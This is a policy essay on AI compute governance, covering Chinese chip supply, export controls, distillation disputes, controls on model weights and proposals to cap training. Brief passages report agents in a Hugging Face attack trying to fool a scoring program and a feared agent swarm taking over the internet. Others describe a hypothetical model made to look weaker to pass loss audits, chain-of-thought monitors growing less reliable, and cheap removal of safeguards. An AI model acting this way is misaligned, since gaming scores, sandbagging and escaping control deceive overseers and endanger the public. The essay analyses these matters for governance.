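Chinese chipmakers have grown quickly. In the first half of 2026, Nvidia shipped 678,000 AI chips in China, down 44% from a year earlier, while Huawei shipped 572,000, up 86%. The investment firm AdValorem cites these figures from the market researcher IDC in *1‑Quarter Shift* (2026). Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found that domestic suppliers had taken more than half of the Chinese market by July.

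These counts make Huawei look closer to Nvidia than it is. They cover only China, leave out smuggled chips, and count weak and strong chips equally. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) projects that Huawei will produce about one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia worldwide. It also projects that Huawei's chips will improve substantially by 2030, but that export controls on manufacturing will probably keep the company from catching up.

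China's effort to make its own chips began well before the October 2022 controls. The government set up a large investment fund for the industry in 2014, and Huawei's first Ascend AI chips also predated the controls, so some growth in domestic chips would have happened anyway. The controls on Nvidia gave Chinese manufacturers customers who might otherwise have refused to switch, while the controls on equipment and memory limited how many chips those manufacturers could make. Huawei's 86% growth reflects both effects, and the sales figures don't show the size of each.

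#### The gap between models

In January 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had been about seven months behind the best American ones on average since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. It measured the time between an American model reaching a score on its index of many benchmarks and a Chinese model matching that score.

America's seven-month lead in models is much shorter than its 20-month lead in hardware because Chinese developers can learn from published research and from the behaviour of American models. Until recently, they could also rent chips abroad. American compute, meanwhile, is split among several competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers.

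Nobody knows what the gap would have been without the controls, because nearly all the scores date from after October 2022. The controls also took time to have any effect. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, which Chinese companies could buy legally until October 2023. A small gap in 2024 was therefore poor evidence that the controls had failed, though many people took it as such. The controls may not explain all of the present gap either, because American companies also have more money to spend and started building large language models earlier.

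#### What Chinese developers say

Developers' accounts support the view that compute is a real constraint. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In December 2025, DeepSeek acknowledged that its newly published V3.2 model had less general knowledge than the leading closed models because it had been trained with less compute. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then a leader of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that meeting demand took up most of the team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal to research.

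The people making these statements have a motive to excuse being behind, but DeepSeek's statement is fairly specific and fits what pretraining is known to contribute. High prices are another sign of scarcity. Downing reports that the black-market price of a rack of Nvidia's B300 chips had risen to $2.8 million by November.

Shortages may also have pushed Chinese companies to use chips more efficiently. DeepSeek, for example, worked hard to get around the H800's slower connections between chips. But efficient training saves money for everyone, and American companies pursue it too. At most, the controls changed which methods Chinese engineers worked on first, and better methods would have been even more useful to them with more chips.

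### Lost sales, self-sufficiency and time

Supporters of the controls argue that even a temporary delay is valuable because it gives the US more time to prepare defences against a rival's military use of AI. They also expect compute to matter more as companies use AI to do research, because a country with more chips can then run more AI systems as researchers as well as train larger models.

Huang argues that the US benefits most when the world's AI runs on American technology. Sales to China pay for Nvidia's next chips and keep Chinese programmers using Nvidia's software. Once a company has rewritten its programs for Huawei's chips, Nvidia may struggle to win it back. On this view, the controls trade lasting influence for a delay of a few months. Analysts quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market* expect China to switch almost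 entirely to Chinese suppliers.

Nvidia has lost sales in China, but the loss is easy to overstate. According to IDC, it shipped roughly 530,000 fewer chips there in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. The drop was partly due to Beijing discouraging purchases. As long as customers elsewhere want more chips than TSMC can make, Nvidia can sell them much of the output that would have gone to China. The lost sales would hurt Nvidia more if demand in other countries weakened.

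The argument about self-sufficiency depends on which exports the US restricts. If the US stopped selling chips to China but kept selling the machines and memory needed to make them, it would help Chinese chipmakers by giving them a captive market. If it also restricts the machines, Chinese manufacturers may have plenty of customers but be unable to supply them. Somala and Bye's estimate suggests that this is roughly the current situation, and that the equipment controls have a more lasting effect than the better-known controls on chips.

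Selling the H200 is harder to justify on these grounds. The sale gives Chinese developers computing power while Huawei can't supply enough of it, and China's government can still require them to switch to domestic chips once Huawei can. The main arguments for the sale are that it brings in revenue and keeps Chinese developers dependent on Nvidia's software. But that dependence will last only if China's government allows it to, and the government's response to the H20 suggests it won't.

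The dispute is harder to settle because no one knows how long the delay will last. If China needs until the mid-2030s to make competitive chips in large numbers, and the most important advances in AI come before then, the controls could matter a great deal. If AI progress slows and China catches up in chip manufacturing, the US will have given up a large market for a temporary lead.

### A rival's access and a model's safety

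BIS says the November rule is meant to stop foreign adversaries from using American computing power for purposes such as weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation. Who needs a licence depends on nationality and ownership, so a careful Chinese developer faces the same restrictions as a reckless one. An American developer can buy as many chips as it can afford without showing that its models are safe. OpenAI would not have needed an export licence for the chips that ran the agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face.

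Export controls are a form of what Sastry and colleagues call allocation, and they could improve safety only indirectly. If the leading developers are well ahead, they can take some time to test a model before they release it, but the export rules don't require them to. A Chinese developer short of compute might also cut its safety work first, because that work brings in no customers.

Under the remote-access rule, data centres have to find out who owns their customers and how much computing power those customers can use, and they need records to support a licence application. A safety regulator would want the same information about every very large customer, including American ones. But BIS collects it to keep certain foreign companies out, so it learns least about American developers, who train most of the world's most capable models.

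## Attempts to control algorithms and model weights

Governments have tried to control training methods and finished models, though both are harder to contain than AI chips. Smuggling a rack of chips takes buyers, transport and false paperwork, while a training method can leave a country in an email or in somebody's memory, and a model can leave as a file. The United States first tried such controls on encryption, long before modern AI, and the disputes that followed still limit what its government can do.

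### The fight over encryption

In 1977 three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman, invented an encryption method now called RSA. Anyone can use a published pair of numbers to encode a message, but only the holder of a third, secret number can read it. The core of the method fits on one line:

$$c = m^{e} \bmod n \qquad \text{and} \qquad m = c^{d} \bmod n$$

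Here $m$ is the message written as a number, $c$ is the coded version, $n$ and $e$ are public, and $d$ is secret. ("Mod $n$" means the remainder after dividing by $n$.)

*Scientific American* described the method that August and invited readers to write to MIT for the full paper, and thousands did. But in July an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, had warned a professional society of engineers that presenting such research at international conferences could violate the law on arms exports. MIT stopped mailing the paper while its lawyers considered the question, then sent it out. The NSA said the employee had acted alone.

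The government also tried secrecy orders, which forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications. In 1978 it imposed one on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, but after protests it lifted the order within months. The same year, Justice Department lawyers concluded that it was unconstitutional to use the arms-export rules to stop private researchers from publishing ideas about encryption. The NSA eventually settled for asking researchers to submit papers for voluntary review.

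A court order against RSA would have achieved little by then. Thousands of people had the paper, and anyone who understood it could explain it to someone else. Keeping the method secret from the start had not worked for long either. Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, had found essentially the same method in 1973. GCHQ kept it secret until 1997, but the MIT team discovered it independently about four years after Cocks.

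#### Source code as speech

In the early 1990s, American law treated encryption software as a munition. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program, and the State Department said he needed an export licence. Bernstein sued, and in 1996 a federal district court ruled that source code (a program in the form people write and read) is speech protected by the First Amendment. An appeals court panel agreed in 1999, but the court withdrew that decision so that more of its judges could rehear the case. The government loosened its export rules in January 2000, and the case ended without another appeals ruling.

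Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, challenged export rules that restricted him from posting encryption programs on a course website. In April 2000 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but it did not rule out all restrictions on code. It sent the case back to a lower court to consider the looser export rules the government had since issued. The next year another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, reasoning that the law was aimed at what the program did and not at the ideas in it.

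These cases probably protect an American researcher who publishes a paper on a new training method, and they give some protection to the code that implements it. It is less clear whether they protect model weights. No one writes the numbers individually or can read them as a statement of ideas, so a judge might treat them more like a machine part than an essay. But researchers publish weights to share results, and other researchers study them. No appeals court seems to have decided the question. The precedents bind only American courts, so they don't restrain a government such as China's.

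A reader of the RSA paper could use its encryption method on an ordinary computer, but a reader of the Transformer paper still needed data and many chips to build a large model. Publishing an AI method therefore lets readers do less than publishing an encryption method does, at least until someone also publishes the weights.

### Secrecy, know-how and staff

AI companies slow the spread of methods mainly by not describing them. Google published the Transformer in 2017, when leading companies still shared most of their important research. In March 2023, OpenAI left the model's size, structure, training data and training method out of its technical report on GPT-4, citing competition and safety.

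How long secrecy delays competitors varies. OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without giving any detailed account of its training, and hid the model's full reasoning from users. About four months later, DeepSeek released R1, along with a paper describing how reinforcement learning had produced similar abilities. Competitors already knew from OpenAI's announcement that the approach worked, which is often the most valuable thing to know. But the basic method was fairly simple, and a more complicated one might stay secret for longer.

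Papers also leave out much of what a method's inventors know. They usually describe what worked, while the failed attempts stay in internal notes and researchers' memories. Failed runs and other experiments took most of the compute behind Olmo 3, so knowing what not to try can save a competitor a lot of compute.

People take this knowledge, including which experiments failed, with them when they change jobs, and no court can make them forget it. California, where several of the leading companies are based, does not enforce most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor. Companies can still protect documents. In January 2026, a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and stealing trade secrets about the company's AI infrastructure.

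Governments have some ways to restrict people with technical knowledge. American export law can treat sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the US as an export to that person's country. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the US. Such measures probably slow the spread of know-how, but they are a disadvantage for a country that, like the US, wants to attract foreign researchers.

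Company secrecy hides methods from regulators and independent safety researchers as well as from competitors. A government could ask for the details in confidence, but it would then have to protect a collection of secrets that rival intelligence services would want.

### The American control on model weights

The US government's most direct attempt to control trained models was part of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which is better known for its worldwide licensing of chips. The rule created an export classification called 4E091. According to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, by the law firm Wiley, this classification covered the unpublished weights of models trained with $10^{26}$ or more operations. Sending such weights to any country required a licence unless an exception applied. BIS would normally approve applications for 18 countries and territories, including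 Japan, Taiwan and the UK, and refuse the rest.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* also applied to some models trained abroad. If a developer used advanced chips covered by American export law to train a model above the limit, the weights could fall under American law too, as a Taiwanese chip can. The rule also required cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if they were helping to train such a model for a company based in certain countries.

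Open-weight models were exempt, partly because American export rules generally don't apply to information that is already public, and a licence requirement would have little effect once anyone could download the weights. BIS also judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time, partly because the best of them were less capable than the best closed ones. It also exempted closed models that were less capable than the best open-weight model, since a buyer who was refused one could download something better.

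As a result, a single release anywhere in the world could have narrowed what the control covered. If a Chinese company had published a model as good as America's best, classification 4E091 would have protected almost nothing. It would also not have covered most of the Claude models released in 2026, because they fell below its compute threshold.

Nobody found out how well the rule would work. According to GAO, the US Congress's audit office, companies had to start complying on May 15, 2025, but BIS announced that month that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster reports that the November 2026 rule on rented chips removed the classification. This changed little in practice, but it left the US without an export classification written for model weights.

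Even if it had been enforced, the licence requirement would have dealt mainly with lawful transfers, such as an American company storing its weights in a data centre overseas, because people stealing weights would not have applied for a licence. The requirement also didn't stop customers abroad from sending questions to a model on an American server and keeping the answers.

### China's control on recommendation algorithms

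China has had more success controlling an algorithm that its owner had never published. In August 2020, President Trump ordered the Chinese company ByteDance to sell the American business of its video app, TikTok. Later that month, China revised its catalogue of restricted technology exports for the first time in 12 years. The additions included technology for personalised recommendations based on data analysis, which clearly covers the system that chooses what TikTok's users see. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to include the algorithm in a sale.

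The 2020 sale never happened. In 2024 Congress passed a law banning TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business. When the American and Chinese governments reached an outline agreement in September 2025, a Chinese official said it included licensing the algorithm. The deal closed in January 2026. A new company with mostly non-Chinese investors took charge of the American algorithm and is to retrain it on American users' data. ByteDance kept just under 20% of the company. China's export control probably helped ByteDance license the algorithm instead of giving it up.

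This worked because ByteDance still had the code and wanted to obey Chinese law. The control gave Beijing a say in one sale, but it couldn't stop other companies from building recommendation systems for short videos, and Meta and Google had already built them. The case is good evidence that a state can stop a company from handing over a secret, but it provides no evidence that ideas can be kept from spreading.

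China has since used similar powers in a case more directly about AI. In December 2025, Meta agreed to buy Manus, a maker of AI agents whose Chinese founders had moved the company to Singapore. In January 2026, China's Commerce Ministry said it would examine whether the purchase complied with Chinese law on technology exports and overseas investment. Moving a company's headquarters therefore doesn't necessarily free its technology from the control of the country where engineers developed it.

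### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher). Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. In the classic form, the student learns from the probability the teacher gives to every possible next token:

$$L = -\sum_{v} p_{\text{teacher}}(v)\, \ln p_{\text{student}}(v)$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$ in the vocabulary. Outsiders usually see only the text the teacher produced, so for them the sum reduces to a single term, $-\ln p_{\text{student}}(v)$ for the token that appeared. Developers use the same loss in pretraining. Distillation is hard to regulate as a method because the training program processes the teacher's answers like any other text. Distillation doesn't require the teacher's weights or source code.

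A small number of good answers from one model can help train another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University turned about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 into 10,750 training examples in two languages and used them to further train one of Alibaba's models. The researchers warned that relying too heavily on distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

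#### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of copying Claude's abilities without permission. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these exchanges and DeepSeek for about 150,000, or less than 1%.

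In a joint advisory in September, the NSA, CISA (the US cybersecurity agency) and FBI (2026) accused six companies, the three that Anthropic had accused plus Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI, of making distillation the core of their development strategy. The agencies think the Chinese government probably knew about the distillation.

China rejected the US claims about distillation. Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, published in the state-run *Global Times*, that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson called distillation a neutral technique that American companies use too. The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. DeepSeek had earlier denied deliberately training R1 on OpenAI's outputs, though it acknowledged that its web data might contain some.

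The two governments had already discussed the matter in July. According to AsiaOne, American officials warned that some of the collection could amount to intellectual property theft, and Chinese officials said they were open to acting in such cases but made no firm commitment. Distillation itself is not illegal. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of service, so it is mainly a contract issue. A copyright claim would be difficult in the US, where copyright requires a human author. Creating fraudulent accounts may be easier to punish than using the models' answers.

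#### How much distillation explains

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers large-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, saying that engineering, algorithms, data and model design also mattered.

The amount of text extracted was probably too small for distillation to have replaced pretraining. The American agencies say the six companies extracted "billions of tokens". Even 100 billion would be only about 0.6% of the 15.6 trillion tokens that Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. But that much carefully chosen text could matter a great deal in post-training, which added much of the ability of recent reasoning models. So distillation may explain a large part of the progress in programming and tool use, which Anthropic says the three companies were seeking, but much less of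 the progress in general knowledge.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls because large-scale distillation requires advanced chips. The argument has some merit, since the student model, which learns from another model's outputs, must still be capable itself. But distillation also lets a developer get more from the chips it has, which weakens the controls. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restricting their access to chips, so its interpretation deserves more caution than its count of accounts.

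A better test came when American companies made distillation harder. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) says early evidence suggests that new defences cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90% to 99%. In OpenAI's tests, attempts to extract its models' hidden reasoning succeeded 54.0% of the time with GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% with GPT-6.2 Astra, according to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026). Both companies also tightened their access rules in November. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI now screens outside services that offer direct access to its models, while Anthropic clarified which people and businesses its regional restrictions cover.

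There are early signs that these defences are having an effect. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Z.AI missed its November target for its next flagship model partly because of them. If Chinese progress slows markedly over the coming months, Washington's view will look stronger, but it will be hard to separate the effect of these defences from that of the restrictions on rented chips, which began at almost the same time. Z.AI has also released a smaller model and says a new design lets that model match others about three to four times its size. If so, better algorithms can make up for some of what a developer loses in chips or training data.

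Distillation is unusual because the companies being copied can act against it themselves. An American developer controls its own servers and can change what customers see. Governments can help by passing warnings between companies, and may not need a new law on distillation itself.

### Chinese weights in American products

Model weights also come into the United States from China. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House's committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The investigation found that companies large and small were adopting these models because they were cheap, adaptable and competitive with leading American systems (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026).

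IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models to help with about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and that the food delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models, spending at least $5,000 to run each family. Neither company had paid or signed a contract with a Chinese developer, so trade and spending figures would not reveal that they use the models. The Chinese origin of Cursor's Composer 2 became public only because an independent developer recognised the Moonshot model it was built on.

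The chairs compare the models to Huawei network equipment, which the US is now paying billions of dollars to remove. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports their warning that removing the models could also take years. But DoorDash estimated that it would need six months to replace one deeply embedded model and said it could switch away from most of the others almost immediately. Replacing a file on a server is usually easier than replacing equipment on thousands of towers, but finding every copy is much harder because a company can adapt a model, rename it and build it into something else.

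The chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to have sellers list the models in their products. A government can enforce these rules about use against companies it can inspect, but they wouldn't stop anyone else from downloading the weights.

In April 2026, Anthropic considered Claude Mythos Preview too good at hacking for general release. By September, according to the House committee, an American developer had found that a new open-weight model from Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) was about as good at building complete software attacks. Anthropic says Zhipu had distilled the hacking abilities of leading American models. If that is right, an important part of Mythos Preview's dangerous abilities became downloadable within five months, even though Anthropic kept its weights private. The committee says someone can remove the Zhipu model's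 safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

China's government could restrict such releases more easily than America's, at least legally. So far it has mostly encouraged open models to gain influence abroad, but the House committee mentions reports that Beijing has considered limiting foreign access to the most advanced ones. Such a limit would apply only to future models, and those that Chinese companies have already published would remain in use.

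### What open research is worth

Encryption is the strongest historical argument against controlling methods. Researchers around the world tested the published methods, found the weak ones and improved the rest, and online banking and shopping came to depend on the results. If the NSA had succeeded in restricting them in 1977, it would have denied Americans a useful tool that a competent foreign government would soon have had anyway.

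AI research benefits from openness in similar ways. O'Brien and colleagues needed published training methods to test whether filtering keeps knowledge out of a model, and Black and colleagues needed Evo 2's weights to find out how easily someone could undo its safeguards. Without such work, outsiders would have to take a company's word for how safe its models are. Open methods also help small developers and universities, which can't afford to rediscover everything by experiment. American companies would also lose something, since Chinese developers publish many of the methods they use.

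A rule against publishing general training methods would therefore be bad policy, because it would give up most of these benefits for a delay that might last only months. US courts might also strike it down. The same objections apply more strongly to proposals to ban some kinds of AI research altogether. Companies already keep their most valuable methods secret for commercial reasons, so a government that wanted more delay could get some by helping them guard against spies.

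The balance is different for the weights of a highly capable model, because anyone who downloads them can use the model without knowing how it was made. A rule requiring developers to test such a model for a few specific dangers before publishing its weights would leave papers and nearly all open models unaffected. The rule would work best if other countries with leading developers adopted it too. Even if they didn't, it could delay the release of a dangerous ability, provided that no comparable model was already available to download.

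## Proposals to cap training itself

A cap on training would stop every developer at the same point. By contrast, compute thresholds in current law let a developer train a model of any size as long as it meets certain duties, and export controls deny chips only to some buyers. No government has adopted a cap, but there are two detailed ideas for where to set it. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) have drafted a treaty that would set it in FLOP, and OpenAI's chief scientist wants to set it by pretraining loss.

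### A treaty that limits compute

MIRI, an American non-profit, has long argued that AI far more capable than people would probably wipe out humanity. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Aaron Scher and colleagues at MIRI drafted a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training above $10^{24}$ FLOP and post-training above $10^{23}$, and require monitoring of runs above $10^{22}$. Owners would have to register any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips. The treaty would also make some kinds of research illegal.

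The main cap is far below the frontier. A developer could still train a model the size of GPT-3, but Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times as much compute as the cap allows and Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. The margin matters because methods improve. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, a developer could match Llama without breaking the cap after

$$t = \frac{\ln 38}{\ln 3} \approx 3.3\ \text{years}$$

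Llama came out in July 2024, so that would be in late 2027. The same calculation for Grok 4 gives early 2031. A cap set just under the frontier would have gained much less time.

Post-training needs its own limit because existing models would stay in use, and a company could make one much more capable through reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did in moving from GPT-4o to o3. The limit of $10^{23}$ FLOP is about 0.25% of Llama's training compute. That is more than enough for ordinary fine-tuning but too little for the very large reinforcement learning runs that some developers now carry out. The limit would not stop someone from restoring knowledge that a developer had filtered out. In the October study of protein models, doing so took less than 1/4,000 of the limit.

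Monitoring starts at a hundredth of the main cap, so inspectors would see many legal runs. They could check that a run stops where its developer said it would, and they might notice if new methods were making small models unexpectedly capable.

The 16-chip figure makes sense given the other three. At the speed Meta reported for Llama, 16 H100s would need about five years to reach $10^{24}$ FLOP. A slightly smaller, unregistered cluster therefore couldn't realistically be used to break the main ban, although it could exceed the post-training limit in about six months and the monitoring threshold in under three weeks. Sixteen H100s cost roughly half a million dollars, so registration would spare nearly all individuals but not most university computing centres.

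The research ban covers work that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. Without it, better training methods would gradually make the compute limits less effective. The ban is the part of the treaty that fits worst with American law, because the courts would probably protect a researcher who published a new training method.

### How other treaty proposals compare

*How to Catch a GPU*, a study by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten of the Existential Risk Observatory, compares the MIRI draft with seven other proposals. The strict caps in these proposals range from $10^{24}$ to $10^{27}$ FLOP. A cap of $10^{27}$ FLOP would not have stopped any publicly known training run. It would limit future models, while the MIRI cap would also prevent companies from replacing their current ones.

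The proposals also differ in how they would be enforced. The table compares the MIRI draft with plans by Al Ramiah and colleagues, Miotti and colleagues, and Anthony Aguirre, all from 2025.

| Measure | Scher and colleagues | Al Ramiah and colleagues | Miotti and colleagues | Aguirre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move all AI chips into monitored sites | Yes | No | No | No |
| Inspectors on site | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
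| Official approval before training | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Limits on chip production | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Satellite search for hidden sites | Yes | No | Yes | No |

Koopmanschap and Barten found that most of the eight proposals focus more on monitoring declared chips than on finding undeclared ones. Neither Al Ramiah and colleagues nor Aguirre includes a way to search for hidden sites. This is a serious gap in a treaty between rivals, because a government that wanted to cheat would presumably use undeclared chips.

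### How inspectors could check compliance

Under the MIRI draft, owners would move their chips into monitored facilities. Inspectors would have access to the buildings, cameras would show whether anyone had tampered with the equipment, and sensors would record power use and network traffic. Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared training run to check the result the developer reported. If they still couldn't tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off and let inspectors confirm that they stayed off.

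A registry would track each new chip from the factory to one of these sites. Koopmanschap and Barten think this is feasible today because the supply chain is so concentrated. In the worst case, governments could halt production. The study covers only technical feasibility, not legal, commercial and sovereignty problems, which are probably harder.

Other methods rely on data that companies already have or on functions built into chips. Samar Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates how ready each one is.

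| Method | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' usage and billing records | Usable now | Miss chips that a developer owns itself |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | Usable now if the owner cooperates | No systematic tests against owners who try to deceive it |
| Identity checks on large customers | Needs engineering work, but no basic research | Providers would have to coordinate |
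| Electricity monitoring | Usable now for rough detection | Can't tell AI training from work such as climate modelling |
| Counters inside chips that add up operations | Needs research and development | No working prototype built for this purpose |

In a cooperative setting, the software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. The H100 already counts its own operations, but engineers designed those counters for finding faults, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. A trustworthy version might put a separate guard processor in a sealed case, or scatter thousands of tiny locks across the chip, taking up less than 1% of an H100's area. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such functions and another four years to get them into enough chips. The methods that a treaty between distrustful states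 needs most, including chip counters and cryptographic proof of how someone trained a model, are also the least mature. A treaty signed in 2027 would have to depend mainly on inspectors, registries and company records.

#### Finding chips nobody has declared

Epoch AI has located sites that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. It attributes about 1.1 million of the rest to China. The others belong to small known companies and unknown owners. Epoch AI looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments could find many more.

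Satellites reliably detect facilities that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. At the speed Meta reported, 10,000 H100s would reach $10^{24}$ FLOP in about three days and $10^{27}$ in about eight years. Satellites could therefore help a great deal in enforcing a loose cap but hardly at all in enforcing MIRI's. Spreading training over many sites makes it even harder to detect.

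Koopmanschap and Barten reply that if the registry records every new chip, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only once, when the treaty begins. That is true, but recording every new chip would be hard. Smugglers have already taken many restricted chips to China, and those chips would already be there when a treaty began. The parties would also have to lower the cap as methods improve, which would make the search harder each time.

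### A limit based on pretraining loss

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September 2026 that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. In November, he published OpenAI's pretraining losses in an essay that also proposed "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. Developers would agree not to train models below a certain loss until their ability to understand and monitor models reached a concrete milestone. They would then agree on the next limit.

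A possible milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, programs that scan a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Pachocki expects these monitors to become less reliable as models improve.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, quotes the relevant passage, which gives no figure for the first limit. Pachocki does expect "further transformative capabilities" once loss on OpenAI's code falls to between 0.68 and 0.70. OpenAI's unreleased November model was at 0.732. At the 2026 pace that Cotra and Denain measured, the company would enter that range after

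$$\frac{0.732 - 0.70}{0.156} \approx 0.2\ \text{years}$$

or about two and a half months. At the pace before 2026 it would take about a year and a half. If the recent pace lasts, developers have very little time to agree on a first limit.

Unlike a cap on training compute, a limit on loss does not weaken as training methods improve. However, a government can learn a model's loss only from the developer or by getting access to the model.

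#### Comparing and cheating

The companies' loss figures can't yet be compared directly. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two models predict a 1,000-character passage equally well, each with a total loss of 200. If one splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other into 320, their average losses per token are 0.80 and about 0.63, so the second looks much closer to the limit. Dividing by characters instead gives 0.20 for both, so this problem is fairly easy to fix. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that an independent body could compile a shared test text for every company.

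Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues imagine a very capable model that never produces the letter Z. It gives every token containing a Z zero probability, so its loss on ordinary text is infinite and it would pass any loss limit. Auditors would notice something so crude, but a company might make a model look worse in subtler ways, or train it for a task other than predicting the next token. Auditors would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to see whether the missing ability came back.

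### Anthropic's reply

In Anthropic's reply of December 4, Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The first is that loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning. The second, according to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), is that companies could shift their loss figures by changing how they train or how they format the test. The third is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be more dangerous.

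That last worry has some support. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever scores well, and the agents in the Hugging Face attack were trying to fool a scoring program. But companies are already expanding reinforcement learning even though pretraining isn't limited, so it isn't clear how much a limit would add.

Kaplan would rather track several measures, including a model's general ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that Kaplan also called for evaluators inside the companies, while OpenAI's essays on the subject named no outside verifier. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* had already suggested publishing how much research AI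 does, how well people oversee AI agents and how a company divides its compute.

A company would find it harder to manipulate several measures than one. But someone would have to decide how much each measure counts, and a company that did well on two and badly on the third could dispute the weighting for months. Pachocki's proposal also allows for "other measurements", so the two companies' positions may be closer than the exchange suggests.

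### Amodei's plan to pace the frontier

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons: AI's growing role in building its successors and the attack on Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over much of the internet. Under his three-step plan, companies would let outside evaluators work among their staff, democratic countries and their companies would coordinate on safety standards and the pace of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states.

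Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies would keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first.

This second essay, from November, sets out principles for a law. Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a frontier model or use one internally, and government agencies or licensed testers would examine the model. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the government could block training as well as releases if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve the next one. *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’* (Parekh, 2026) describes another principle,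 that a model that reached a certain level of ability could not proceed without matching progress in safety and security.

### Voluntary steps and what a government would have to add

Companies have so far acted voluntarily. OpenAI says it paused training and evaluation of its most advanced models in September, which it says put it at a real competitive disadvantage. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators and has postponed pretraining of its next model from November until at least January. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research on making later models more capable. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh, and describes Anthropic's own steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

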